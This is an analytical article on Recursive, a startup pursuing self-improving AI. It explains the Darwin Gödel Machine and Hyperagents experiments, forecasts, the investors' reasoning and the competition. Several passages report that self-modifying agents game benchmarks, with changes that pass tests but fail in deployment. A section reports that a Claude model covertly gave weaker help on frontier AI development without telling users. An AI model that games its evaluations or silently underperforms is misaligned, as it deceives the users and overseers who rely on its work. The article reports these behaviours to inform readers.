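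Socher calls his proposed solution the Eureka machine, and in July he described it as his "version of going to Mars". It would have four pillars, which are different from Clune's. Clune's pillars are parts of an AI system that a machine could learn to design, while Socher's are places where a machine could get its knowledge and test its ideas:

| Pillar | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Existing knowledge | What people have already discovered and invented |
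| Measurement data | Scientific readings from the physical world |
| Simulation | Stand-ins for things that nobody can yet measure |
| Physical laboratories | Automated experiments, for when the other sources fail or need a final check |

A swarm of agents would work across all of these, in fields from physics and medicine to economics. Socher includes web search in the knowledge pillar. He has a commercial interest in search through You.com, although an automated scientist would plainly need some way to look things up.

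The boldest claim is in the simulation pillar. Socher said that people can verify anything they can simulate, and then solve it with AI. This works well for a board game, where the simulation is the game itself. A simulated cell leaves out most of what happens in a real one, so an AI could find a drug that works only in the simulation. The physical laboratories are meant to catch such mistakes, but experiments on living things can take months or years, so the loop would run much more slowly than it does in software.

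PublicAffairs scheduled Socher's book on the plan, *The Eureka Machine* (2026), for September. In it, he argues that AI will bring a century's worth of breakthroughs in the next decade. He expects AI to keep improving itself until it reaches theoretical upper bounds. He told Brandom that those bounds are "astronomical" and that he was trying to formalise them. If the bounds exist, the innovation isn't strictly endless, but they would make little practical difference for a long time.

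The hope of scientific progress on this scale is also one of Clune's main reasons for accepting the risks. The case for expecting such progress still rests mostly on an analogy between AI research and other sciences, where people also propose ideas, try them out and check the results. A system that is good at AI research might therefore do well in chemistry, but Recursive has yet to publish a result from any science outside AI. In Amazon's July announcement, Socher said the company could automate the scientific method itself "if we can close that loop properly".

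### How soon

Clune has given the clearest forecast. He told Schlak in July 2026 that he saw about a 10 per cent chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50 per cent chance within five, by mid-2031. These figures imply a chance of about 5 per cent a year until mid-2028 and then, if it hasn't happened by then, about 18 per cent a year for the next three years.

They also make him more cautious than some people at larger companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to train a more powerful successor without human involvement, according to The Next Web. The two men may have slightly different systems in mind, but that would hardly explain such a large gap.

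Clune supported his forecast by comparing self-improving AI to image generation a decade ago, when the pictures were poor but only a few years away from being startlingly good. He said that solutions exist for all the obstacles and only need refining. The comparison is weak evidence, because many technologies look promising early on and only some take off as image generation did. His percentages reflect that uncertainty better, since he gives an even chance that five years won't be enough.

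Socher is vaguer about timing, and said at the launch only that the technology would take years. In his July talk he compared AI with aviation, which went from the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 to the Moon landing in 1969. He suggested that AI might go from being worse than people at everything to possibly being better at any specific task in "thirty years or so", because everything now moves faster. He didn't say when the thirty years began, so nobody can check the forecast.

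The Next Web reported in May that Recursive planned first to train a system with the abilities of "50,000 doctors", presumably people with doctorates, to automate AI research. It would then run what it called a "Level 1" autonomous training system, with a public launch planned for mid-2026. No system of that name was publicly known by early December. In June the company published results from an automated research system, which may be the same project under another name, but it didn't release the system as a product. The July announcement with Amazon mentions those results but not Level 1.

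## How a program rewrites itself: the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents

Recursive has not published how its system works internally. This explanation draws on papers by its founders and staff about earlier systems that rewrite their own code, and the company's current system may differ. The two most important systems are the Darwin Gödel Machine, from May 2025, and Hyperagents, from March 2026. Clune and his Recursive colleague Jenny Zhang worked on both.

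### The Gödel machine: proof before change

The idea behind both systems comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. His paper *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will help. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who wrote mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

A Gödel machine contains an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also contains a set of axioms, which are formal statements about how its hardware behaves, what its own starting code is and what its designers know about its surroundings. One of the axioms defines the machine's utility, u, for example as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life, taking into account the time that computation uses up. The searcher generates possible rewrites and proofs until it proves a statement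 of this form:

u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

The machine then runs the new code, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality, "go on searching", covers every rewrite that the machine might find later, so a rewrite qualifies only if making it now is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber proves from this that, as long as the axioms are consistent, each change is the best available, so the machine can't get stuck with a small gain that blocks a larger one. The proof also accounts for each change's effects on all later changes, so the machine doesn't need a second program to supervise how it improves itself.

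Some of these proofs would be easy. For example, doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is almost certainly worth the time it takes to install, however utility is defined. But Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove, so the machine has to ignore some real improvements. This didn't worry Schmidhuber, because he thought people couldn't do much either if no proof existed. That seems wrong about engineering, where people adopt unproved improvements every day because they tried them and they worked.

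The larger obstacle is practical. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a test-running tool to a coding agent. The tool may help the agent or confuse it, depending on the task and on the base model's training. To prove that it helps, someone would need axioms describing how a model made of billions of learned numbers reacts to a new instruction, and nobody has any. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no version of Schmidhuber's machine was feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived.

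### The Darwin Gödel Machine: testing instead of proof

Like an engineer, the Darwin Gödel Machine changes its code, runs the new version on a benchmark and records the score. This method lacks Schmidhuber's guarantee, so a change that raises the score may do harm that the benchmark doesn't measure, and the search can get stuck.

It starts from one deliberately simple coding agent. The base model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and it has two tools. One runs commands. The other views and edits files, but can only overwrite a whole file at a time. From there the loop runs as follows:

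```
archive = the first agent and its score
repeat 80 times:
    parent = pick an agent from the archive
    plan   = diagnose one of the parent's failures
    child  = the parent edits a copy of its own code to carry out the plan
    score  = test the child on the benchmark
    if the child works and can still edit code:
        add the child and its score to the archive
```

The rule for picking a parent favours agents that score well and have few children so far. Every agent has some chance of being picked unless its score is perfect, which leaves nothing to improve.

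A separate model, OpenAI's o1, makes the diagnosis from the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, including the faulty solution and the test results. It then proposes one improvement, written as a request a software engineer could carry out. It is instructed to suggest something general, such as a better tool, rather than a fix for that one task. Because o1 is also given the benchmark's hidden tests, answers could in principle leak into the agent's code, but Zhang and colleagues checked the changes by hand and saw no sign of this.

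The parent then carries out the request on its own code. The process is strictly recursive because a child that enters the archive can later become a parent and edit its own code. If the child is better at programming, it should also be better at making these edits.

The loop tests each child in stages to save money. The child first attempts 10 tasks to check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On the more expensive of the two benchmarks, a child attempts another 140 if it solves over 40 per cent of those 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two. The loop discards only children that no longer run or can no longer edit code, so a low-scoring child can still enter the archive.

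### Why the archive keeps weaker agents

Keeping agents that scored worse than their parents looks wasteful. An invented example shows why it can pay.

Suppose the first agent, A, solves 20 per cent of its tasks and has two children, B and C. B has a new tool that replaces a single line instead of a whole file, but its instructions are confusing, so B solves only 17 per cent. C keeps the old tool and adds a reminder to run the tests, which helps it solve 26 per cent.

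A search that always builds on the best agent now works only from C. It next changes the agent to make three attempts at every task and submit the best one. Rewriting whole files three times is slow, so C's child often runs out of time and scores only 28 per cent. If the search had gone back to B, it could have fixed the confusing instructions and reached 30 per cent. Three quick attempts would then have fitted into the time limit and raised the score to 41 per cent. Nobody could have told from B's score that the single-line tool was valuable.

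The Darwin Gödel Machine gives B a reasonable chance of being picked. It assigns each agent a weight,

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor rises with the score. The second halves the weight after one such child and cuts it to a third after two. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights:

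| Agent | Score (α) | Working children (n) | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 2 | 0.016 | 12% |
| B | 17% | 0 | 0.036 | 26% |
| C | 26% | 0 | 0.083 | 62% |

C is the most likely pick, but about one pick in four goes to B, the weakest of the three agents. Many of these picks lead to no improvement, which is a drawback of the method.

Similarly, in the main run of the real experiment, the loop produced agents in rounds 4 and 56 that scored lower than their parents, but both became ancestors of the best agent it found.

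### What the 2025 experiment found

Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent must fix reported problems in real open-source Python software, and they used a version that people had checked for unsolvable tasks. Polyglot consists of shorter exercises in several programming languages. There, Claude still did the self-editing, but a cheaper OpenAI model, o3-mini, attempted the exercises.

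The score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark. These 2025 scores came from models that newer ones have long since overtaken, so they are a poor guide to what such a system could reach today. The comparisons between different versions of the loop are more useful.

| Version of the loop | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
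| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every edit (no self-modification) | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent (no archive) | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, the loop barely improved on SWE-bench and did not improve at all on Polyglot, because one bad edit weakened the agent that had to make all the later ones. Picking only the best agent worked much better, but still scored 8 to 10 points below the full system. This is good evidence for the founders' claim that a search should keep things that don't yet look useful, at least in a search for better agent software.

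Self-modification mattered less. When the original agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 of the 30 points, so ordinary automated search produced most of the gain. Letting improved agents do the editing added the other 11 points and resulted in fewer broken agents. In the full system, 51.3 per cent of the children could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the original agent made all the edits.

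Luck probably doesn't explain the ranking. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which is small next to a 10-point gap. Luck does inflate the absolute scores a little, because a search that keeps the highest of many noisy results favours lucky ones. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7 per cent on the whole benchmark.

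A more serious complication is that the full system cost more to run than the versions it was compared with. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions without an archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each for the same number of rounds. Some of the full system's discoveries also use more computing power on each task. The best agents made several attempts at a problem and then used a model to choose between them. Other discoveries were improvements in the ordinary sense, such as a tool that views selected lines of a file and replaces short pieces of text.

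The result compared well with human work. On SWE-bench, the best agent roughly matched the leading open-source agent whose score the benchmark's organisers had reproduced. On Polyglot, it clearly beat Aider, a coding agent that its developer had tested against that benchmark for a year. It still fell short of the best commercial agents. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that developed the system with Clune's university laboratory, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such machines improve more with more computing power.

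### What the machine could not change

All of these gains came from the harness, the code around the base model. The base model never changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent could in principle rewrite its own training code and train a new model, but they left that for later because of the computing it would take. The loop also could not change the archive's rules, the diagnosis instructions or the benchmark.

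The Darwin Gödel Machine meets about half of Socher's test. It proposes, builds and tests changes to itself without human help, but it doesn't have access to the base model, which the test also requires.

A harness might also be useful only to the model it grew up with. To find out, Zhang and colleagues put different base models into the finished agents:

| Benchmark and new base model | First agent's harness | Evolved harness |
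|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper concludes that the improvements carry over between models. They clearly do on SWE-bench, but on Polyglot the gain when the model is changed is about one point, which suggests that much of what the loop found there compensated for weaknesses in o3-mini. Better models may make some harness improvements unnecessary, so a company that relies on this method would have to keep finding new improvements.

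The fixed benchmark is another limit. Scores on a fixed list of tasks can't rise above 100 per cent, so the search for higher scores isn't open-ended in the sense that Hughes and colleagues defined. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and propose letting the tasks evolve along with the agents. Scores on a fixed benchmark can also be misleading. Sakana AI now lists "self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment" among the failures it has seen in two years of building such systems.

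### Hyperagents: editing the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine works partly because its test and its method of improvement are both coding tasks. An agent that learned to write better poetry would not become better at editing its own program, so the loop would lose the feedback that makes it recursive. People also wrote the diagnosis step specifically for coding agents.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried to remove both restrictions in *Hyperagents* (2026), which describes work done at Meta. They distinguish a *task agent*, which does the job, from a *meta agent*, which edits agents to make them better. Adding another agent to improve the meta agent would start an endless regress, because that agent would need one to improve it too. A *hyperagent* avoids this by combining the task agent and the meta agent in a single program, all of which the meta agent can edit, including itself. Schmidhuber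 had avoided the same regress in much the same way.

Hyperagents keeps the loop and its archive almost the same but removes the diagnosis by o1. The first meta agent gets only a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code, along with the earlier test results and the number of rounds left. If it needs a better way to decide what to change, it has to write one.

On Polyglot, where the original system had a diagnosis step made for the purpose, the hyperagents did about as well without it. They rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The more interesting tests were outside ordinary coding:

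- **Paper review.** The agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it.
- **Robot rewards.** The agent writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while the robot learns by trial and error. In the search the robot had to walk forward. In the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible.

Each version ran five times for 100 rounds. The scores below are medians on test tasks that the search never used:

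| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 in paper review overstates the improvement. The first agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and a coin toss in the right format would get about half of them right. The gain is therefore closer to 0.2 than to 0.7. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant in either task. The fair conclusion is that the hyperagents adapted themselves to the tasks, which people otherwise had to do by hand, and that is still a considerable result.

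In the robot test, for example, the obvious way to reward height is to measure it directly, but a robot trained that way just stands as tall as it can. The hyperagents' reward functions almost always taught the robot to jump. A robot has to crouch before it jumps, so the reward has to allow for its body briefly going down, which is the same lesson as keeping agent B.

The meta agents also changed, according to the logs. Without being told to, they built tools to track scores across generations and a memory file for their conclusions. In one paper-review run, an early version told the task agent to be "rigorous and critical", which proved unreliable. The meta agent concluded that a structured procedure works better than telling the task agent what attitude to take, and wrote a checklist with decision rules. Later it noted that generation 55 was accurate but too harsh, and that generation 66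 had overcorrected and was accepting 94 per cent of papers, so it tightened the criteria again.

### Does the skill of improving transfer?

A meta agent that has learned something general about improving agents should be useful on a task it has never seen. Zhang and colleagues tested this on grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They froze the meta agents of hyperagents from the paper-review and robot runs and gave each meta agent 50 rounds to produce a grader. Their measure, improvement@50, is the test score of the best grader produced minus the score of the starting agent.

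Meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine achieved a median improvement of 0.0. For hyperagents, the result depended on which half moved to the new task:

| What moved to the new task | Median improvement@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

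Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. This is the best evidence in either paper that a system can get better at improving things in general, beyond getting better at its own task. It is also the result that matters most to Recursive, which wants to start with AI research and then move to other sciences.

I would not stretch it that far yet.

The starting score was zero here too because of the answer format, so part of what transferred may just be the practice of reading test results and fixing obvious faults. Grading mathematics is also much more similar to reviewing papers than chemistry is to computer science.

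Longer runs suggest that transfer gives hyperagents an early lead more than a higher final score. After 200 rounds with the meta agent free to change again, transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Combining a transferred meta agent with an existing human-designed grader raised that grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues say that none of this establishes self-accelerating improvement, and progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

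### What is still out of reach

Hyperagents can edit more of themselves than the Darwin Gödel Machine could, but Zhang and colleagues kept the base model, tasks, evaluator and number of rounds fixed, partly for safety and partly to stop agents from gaming the tests. In Chen and colleagues' terms, hyperagents fall between bounded and open-ended self-refinement, because they rewrite their own method of improvement while their results are still measured against an outside standard.

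The rule for picking parents was also fixed, except in one side experiment where the hyperagents started with random picks and could rewrite the rule. In every run they arrived at a version of a well-known statistical method that gives a bonus to rarely tried options. Average test scores across paper review and robot rewards were 0.428 with random picks, 0.491 with the hyperagents' own rules and 0.532 with the human-written rule. The differences were not statistically significant, and they give no evidence that the hyperagents' rules were better than the human-written one.

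Other researchers have improved the rule by hand. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's descendants do. That would help agent B in the example above, but only once B had descendants to judge. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Mendel Gödel Machine that compares agents from separate family lines on the same task and uses the comparison to guide its edits, so a new agent can benefit from more than one line.

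If Recursive's system is to write its own benchmarks, as GV expects, the evaluator matters most. Neither system in Clune's papers is designed to do this. The Red Queen Gödel Machine comes closer, because its agents and their evaluators evolve together, but the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) calls the work preliminary and says only longer searches will show how far it can scale.

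## The investors' case, and a small company's chances against large laboratories

GV gives four reasons for its investment, in this order:

1. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, is producing huge gains, but the industry should complement it with "orthogonal S-curves".
2. AI is code and AI can now code, so an AI system can close the loop and improve itself.
3. This team can build such a system.
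4. The first target is a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs". It would work on AI itself and later on medicine, batteries and fusion power.

The second reason repeats Socher's argument and adds an analogy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, as much as a light bulb, so far more efficient AI must be possible. People who understood aerodynamics built aircraft that fly far faster than birds, and people who understand intelligence might likewise build systems that surpass the brain. This is a fair argument that large gains in efficiency are possible, but the investors also need Recursive to be the company that finds and profits from them.

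GV offers no test for the "50,000 PhDs" target. If Recursive spent all $650 million on running 50,000 artificial researchers, it would have $13,000 in total for each. That would have to cover their experiments as well as their thinking, and experiments are often the more expensive part of AI research.

### S-curves

An S-curve describes something that grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a limit. The usual formula is the logistic function:

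f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, t₀ is the time when the curve reaches half of L, and k sets how steep the curve is. Growth is proportional both to the level already reached and to the share of the ceiling that remains. It is therefore slow at the start, when the level is low, and at the end, when the level is close to the ceiling.

Technologies often follow such curves one after another. Propeller aircraft were close to their top speed when jets began a new curve. In the invented example below, both curves have a ceiling of 100 and a steepness of 1. The first reaches 50 in year 4 and the second in year 10.

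| Year | First curve | Second curve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 6 | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| 8 | 98 | 12 | 110 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 12 | 100 | 88 | 188 |
| 14 | 100 | 98 | 198 |

Progress slows to 20 points between years 6 and 8, then returns to 40 points in the next two years. The second curve is only at 2 in year 6, so an investor who waits for clear results will pay much more. This makes it appealing to buy into Recursive before it has any results. But a technology that will never succeed would also be at about 2, so an early investor can't tell the two apart by their scores.

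### What "orthogonal" has to mean

Two directions are orthogonal if they are at right angles, so moving along one does not change your position along the other. GV's argument holds in full only if the gains from automated research add to the gains from scale and do not depend on scale.

The first condition is at least partly true. The Darwin Gödel Machine showed that a harness evolved with one base model can still help a newer one, though not on every benchmark.

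The second condition fails because the base model that proposes the experiments is itself a product of pre-training, and every experiment uses compute. Announcing Recursive's $410 million cloud contract, Jason Bennett of Amazon Web Services said that self-improving AI creates "a compounding demand for compute" (Amazon, 2026). Bennett's company sells compute, but Socher's view is similar. According to NDTV, he expects that once recursive self-improvement works, processing power will be the main resource for solving humanity's problems, and people will have to decide which disease to spend it on first.

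Discoveries about training usually make each unit of compute go further, so a discovery that every laboratory uses does little to help a small one catch up. Suppose a large laboratory has 100 units of compute and a small one has 1. If a discovery makes every unit do the work of 50, they have the equivalent of 5,000 and 50, and the ratio is still 100 to 1. If it instead gave each laboratory a flat 50 units, they would have 150 and 51, a ratio of about 3 to 1. When a discovery multiplies compute, the small laboratory narrows the gap only by keeping it to itself, and even then it has the equivalent of 50 units to its rival's 100.

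GV's other word, "complement", is therefore more accurate than "orthogonal". Automated research probably complements scale, which would make it most valuable to the companies that already have scale.

### The other backers' reasons

Greycroft, Nvidia and AMD do not appear to have published their reasons for investing. The Next Web (2026) inferred from the chipmakers' involvement that they see self-improving AI as a near-term source of demand for compute. If so, their investment is weak evidence for the founders' thesis, because a chipmaker gains when research companies buy computing power, whether or not the research succeeds.

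Alphabet's position is similar. Besides GV and Google DeepMind, it has a 13.7 per cent stake in Anthropic, worth about $147 billion at Anthropic's November offering price, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. That is more than 30 times Recursive's entire value. Nvidia and AMD bought Anthropic shares too. Investors with stakes in several competing AI companies can do well without believing that Recursive will beat the others.

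Amplify Partners makes a more specific case. Laboratories now train agents on tasks and rewards that people define, and Amplify wrongly claims that such agents are "incapable of discovering new knowledge". The USVC newsletter that announced its stake in Recursive also reported that an OpenAI model had solved an 80-year-old mathematics problem. Amplify is more convincing when it says that the large laboratories have not systematically prioritised some of the founders' specialities, such as programs that design their own training tasks. It also argues for automating AI research before other sciences, because the resulting system could invent a new algorithm if a problem in biology needed one.

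USVC is the most candid of the investors about the price, which it calls "extraordinary" for a company with no publicly accessible product. It justifies the investment mainly by what Recursive would be worth if the thesis is right. If success made Recursive as valuable as Anthropic, at about $1.5 trillion, an investment at a price of $4.65 billion would break even with a 0.3 per cent chance of success, or about 1 in 320. If later funding rounds reduced today's shareholders to a quarter of their present share, the chance would have to be about 1 in 80.

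Those odds don't sound demanding, and many investors would accept them. But the same arithmetic would justify almost any price for any company with the same ambition. The calculation also depends on the chance that this particular company succeeds and keeps the profits, which is smaller than the chance that somebody builds self-improving AI.

### The competition

| Company | Valuation | Means |
|---|---|---|
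| Recursive | $4.65 billion | $650 million raised; fewer than 30 staff in May |
| Discovery Loop | Undisclosed | $1.2 billion raised; 43 staff in December |
| Anthropic | About $1.5 trillion | $119.5 billion share sale in November |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion (its latest target) | Established business, including ChatGPT |
| Sakana AI's self-improvement laboratory | Part of a larger company | Research group in Tokyo, working with modest compute |

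EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives the figures for Anthropic's sale and OpenAI's target. About $2 billion of the proceeds went to Anthropic's founders, who sold some of their own shares. The rest is still about 180 times what Recursive raised.

Compute is the more relevant comparison. Asianet Newsable reported that Anthropic had $70.7 billion of commitments due in the 12 months from 30 September, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about $194 million a day, so in less than four days Anthropic would spend as much as Recursive has raised in total. Much of this capacity serves paying customers, so the gap in research compute is smaller, but even 1% of the commitments would be $707 million a year.

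Discovery Loop is a closer match. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded it in August 2026 with three colleagues from Google. Like Recursive, it plans to automate machine-learning research first and other sciences later. It raised almost twice as much as Recursive within four months. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) says the company is already running experiments "at a scale on par with much larger organizations". Alphabet also invested in Discovery Loop and, according to Mint, is its cloud partner.

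Discovery Loop reports more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which agents work on its models and infrastructure, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. That figure doesn't measure how much the loops improved either one. Dean also claims that his staff are at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere, but Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) notes that he gave no data to support this.

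The new rival mainly weakens GV's third reason. USVC called Recursive's founders the strongest concentration of AI research talent it had seen outside the leading laboratories. That was reasonable when USVC announced its investment, but Dean's team includes three winners of the ACM Prize in Computing and several people who built Google's core systems. Recursive still has the deeper background in open-ended search, so its claim to be special now depends more on that method than on the general quality of its people.

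### Whether a discovery can stay secret

An improvement in training may come down to a few lines of code, which makes it easy to copy. Rocktäschel, one of the founders,
published a safety-testing method called Rainbow Teaming with his colleagues, and Socher told Brandom that it is "now used in all the major labs". A company can choose not to publish, but its staff can still leave for a rival and take what they know.

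Secrecy also doesn't stop others from making the same discovery. This is a particular problem for automated research, because rivals can run similar searches on similar base models, and those with more compute can run more of them. If Recursive's agents find a trick in a month, Anthropic's may find it soon after.

There are two ways around this, and the first is speed. If each discovery helps the system find the next one sooner, Recursive needs to protect each one only until it has a better one, and a rival that copies last month's method is still a month behind. This works only if improvements build on one another quickly.

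The other option is to sell the discoveries to the large laboratories instead of competing with them. A method that cut Anthropic's $70.7 billion of commitments by 1 per cent would save it more than Recursive has raised. But a buyer wants to see that the method works before paying, and once it has seen the method it may not need to pay. Selling the whole company avoids this problem, and Socher has already sold one company, MetaMind, to Salesforce. So the investors could make money even if Recursive never builds superintelligence.

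### Access to the best models

Recursive may also depend on its rivals for tools. The Darwin Gödel Machine used base models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a small company has good reason to keep renting the best models available. Anthropic's actions in June 2026 showed that relying on a rival's models can be risky.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, at the time the most capable model it had made generally available. The model's system card, a document on its safety, disclosed that Fable would, without telling the user, give weaker help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models. The examples included pre-training pipelines, systems for training across many chips, and AI chip design. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it was concerned about speeding up developers who build equally risky systems "without necessarily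 having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

Researchers were furious, partly because nobody could tell whether a poor answer was deliberate. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the company's apology the next day. Anthropic kept the limits but made them visible.

In September, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, still listed "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" that the models won't do. They include distributed training infrastructure, chip design and low-level code for certain non-standard chips. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model answers instead and the user sees a notice. Customers who call the model from their own software have to set up that switch themselves, or a blocked request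 stops. An automated research loop running overnight would need to allow for this.

The limits would probably matter little to Recursive at first. Editing an agent's harness is ordinary software work, and small experiments on small models may not trigger the checks either. Training a large model across thousands of chips is one of the listed tasks, so the restrictions would start to hinder the company as it scaled up. According to the page, Fable is also not recommended for professional drug development, which is one of the later uses the investors have in mind.

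Anthropic's terms of service are more restrictive than its filters. They forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and developing one is arguably Recursive's whole purpose. Recursive could try to negotiate different terms, but Anthropic would have little reason to agree.

Governments can cut off access too. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. It announced a resolution on 1 July, and the models became available again. A longer suspension would be a serious problem for Recursive, which has an office in London.

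None of this would stop Recursive's research, because it has other options. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged Fable's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, so another supplier's model might work. Recursive could also train its own. Ricursive Intelligence, the similarly named chip-design company, trained a 65-billion-parameter model from scratch and puts the full cost of research and development at $32 million, according to TrustList's *Ripple-65B Preview* (2026). That is about 5 per cent of what Recursive raised. Ricursive has also released the model for anyone to download and use.

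Recursive is at a disadvantage because Anthropic's researchers can use their best model for frontier AI research, while outsiders get a weaker one. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites evidence that AI is already speeding up progress at the frontier. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that a company worried about self-improvement should instead let everyone except itself use its top model for this research, so that others could catch up while it stopped advancing (Willison, 2026, *Quoting Jeremy Howard*). That would help Recursive, but leading laboratories are unlikely to do it.

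### Winning on ideas

The best argument for a small company is that a larger budget doesn't guarantee better ideas. Sakana AI, which has set up its own laboratory for recursive self-improvement, promises "progress through ideas, not just compute". It wants to build the most sample-efficient system, meaning the one that learns most from each attempt. Its program ShinkaEvolve needed only 150 attempts to solve optimisation problems that the company says are intractable for brute-force search.

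Sakana's other main example is less convincing. Its ALE-Agent came first in a programming contest against 804 people. Sakana says the agent won by learning from its own failures, "not by burning more inference" (inference is the computing a model does when it answers). But Sakana also says in the same announcement that the agent relied on "massive inference-time scaling", so it evidently needed both the lessons and the extra computing.

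The Darwin Gödel Machine is better evidence that small teams can compete. A university laboratory and a start-up developed it, and a full run on its more expensive benchmark cost about $22,000. Large companies could easily have afforded the experiment, but Clune and his colleagues were the ones who thought it worth doing. A small company can also put everyone on one unusual idea, while a large one needs staff to maintain its products and serve its customers.

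Those first experiments were cheap, but they left out the expensive step of retraining the base model, which Recursive's plan includes. Its best chance is probably to find methods the large laboratories have overlooked, show that they work at small scale, and use the results to raise more money before others notice them. Now that Anthropic, OpenAI and Discovery Loop are automating AI research, there will be fewer overlooked methods to find.

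### The promised products

Revenue would make Recursive less dependent on investors. Socher rejects the label "neolab", an informal name for new AI companies that put research ahead of products. In May he said that consumer applications would arrive within quarters, not years. Nearly seven months later, Recursive had no publicly known product, though he hadn't said how many quarters it would take.

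It is also unclear what the company would sell. An application built on another company's model would bring in money, but it would have little to do with self-improvement and would take up a small staff's time. One built on Recursive's own discoveries would test the plan better, because customers would be paying for what the research produced. Discovery Loop has given no product dates either, though it has begun sharing early results with a small group of companies.

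Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* reports that Anthropic was earning at a rate of $81 billion a year by the end of October, up $10 billion from a month earlier. Anthropic can pay for much of its research out of sales. Until Recursive has sales, it will have to persuade investors to pay for each new round of experiments.

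## The sceptics' case: a familiar practice and a loop that stalls

Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also develops coding agents, doubts that Recursive has the distinctive way of working that its investors are paying for. He says every maker of language models and coding agents already uses its own products to build the next version. If he is right, the term "recursive self-improvement company" applies to all of them.

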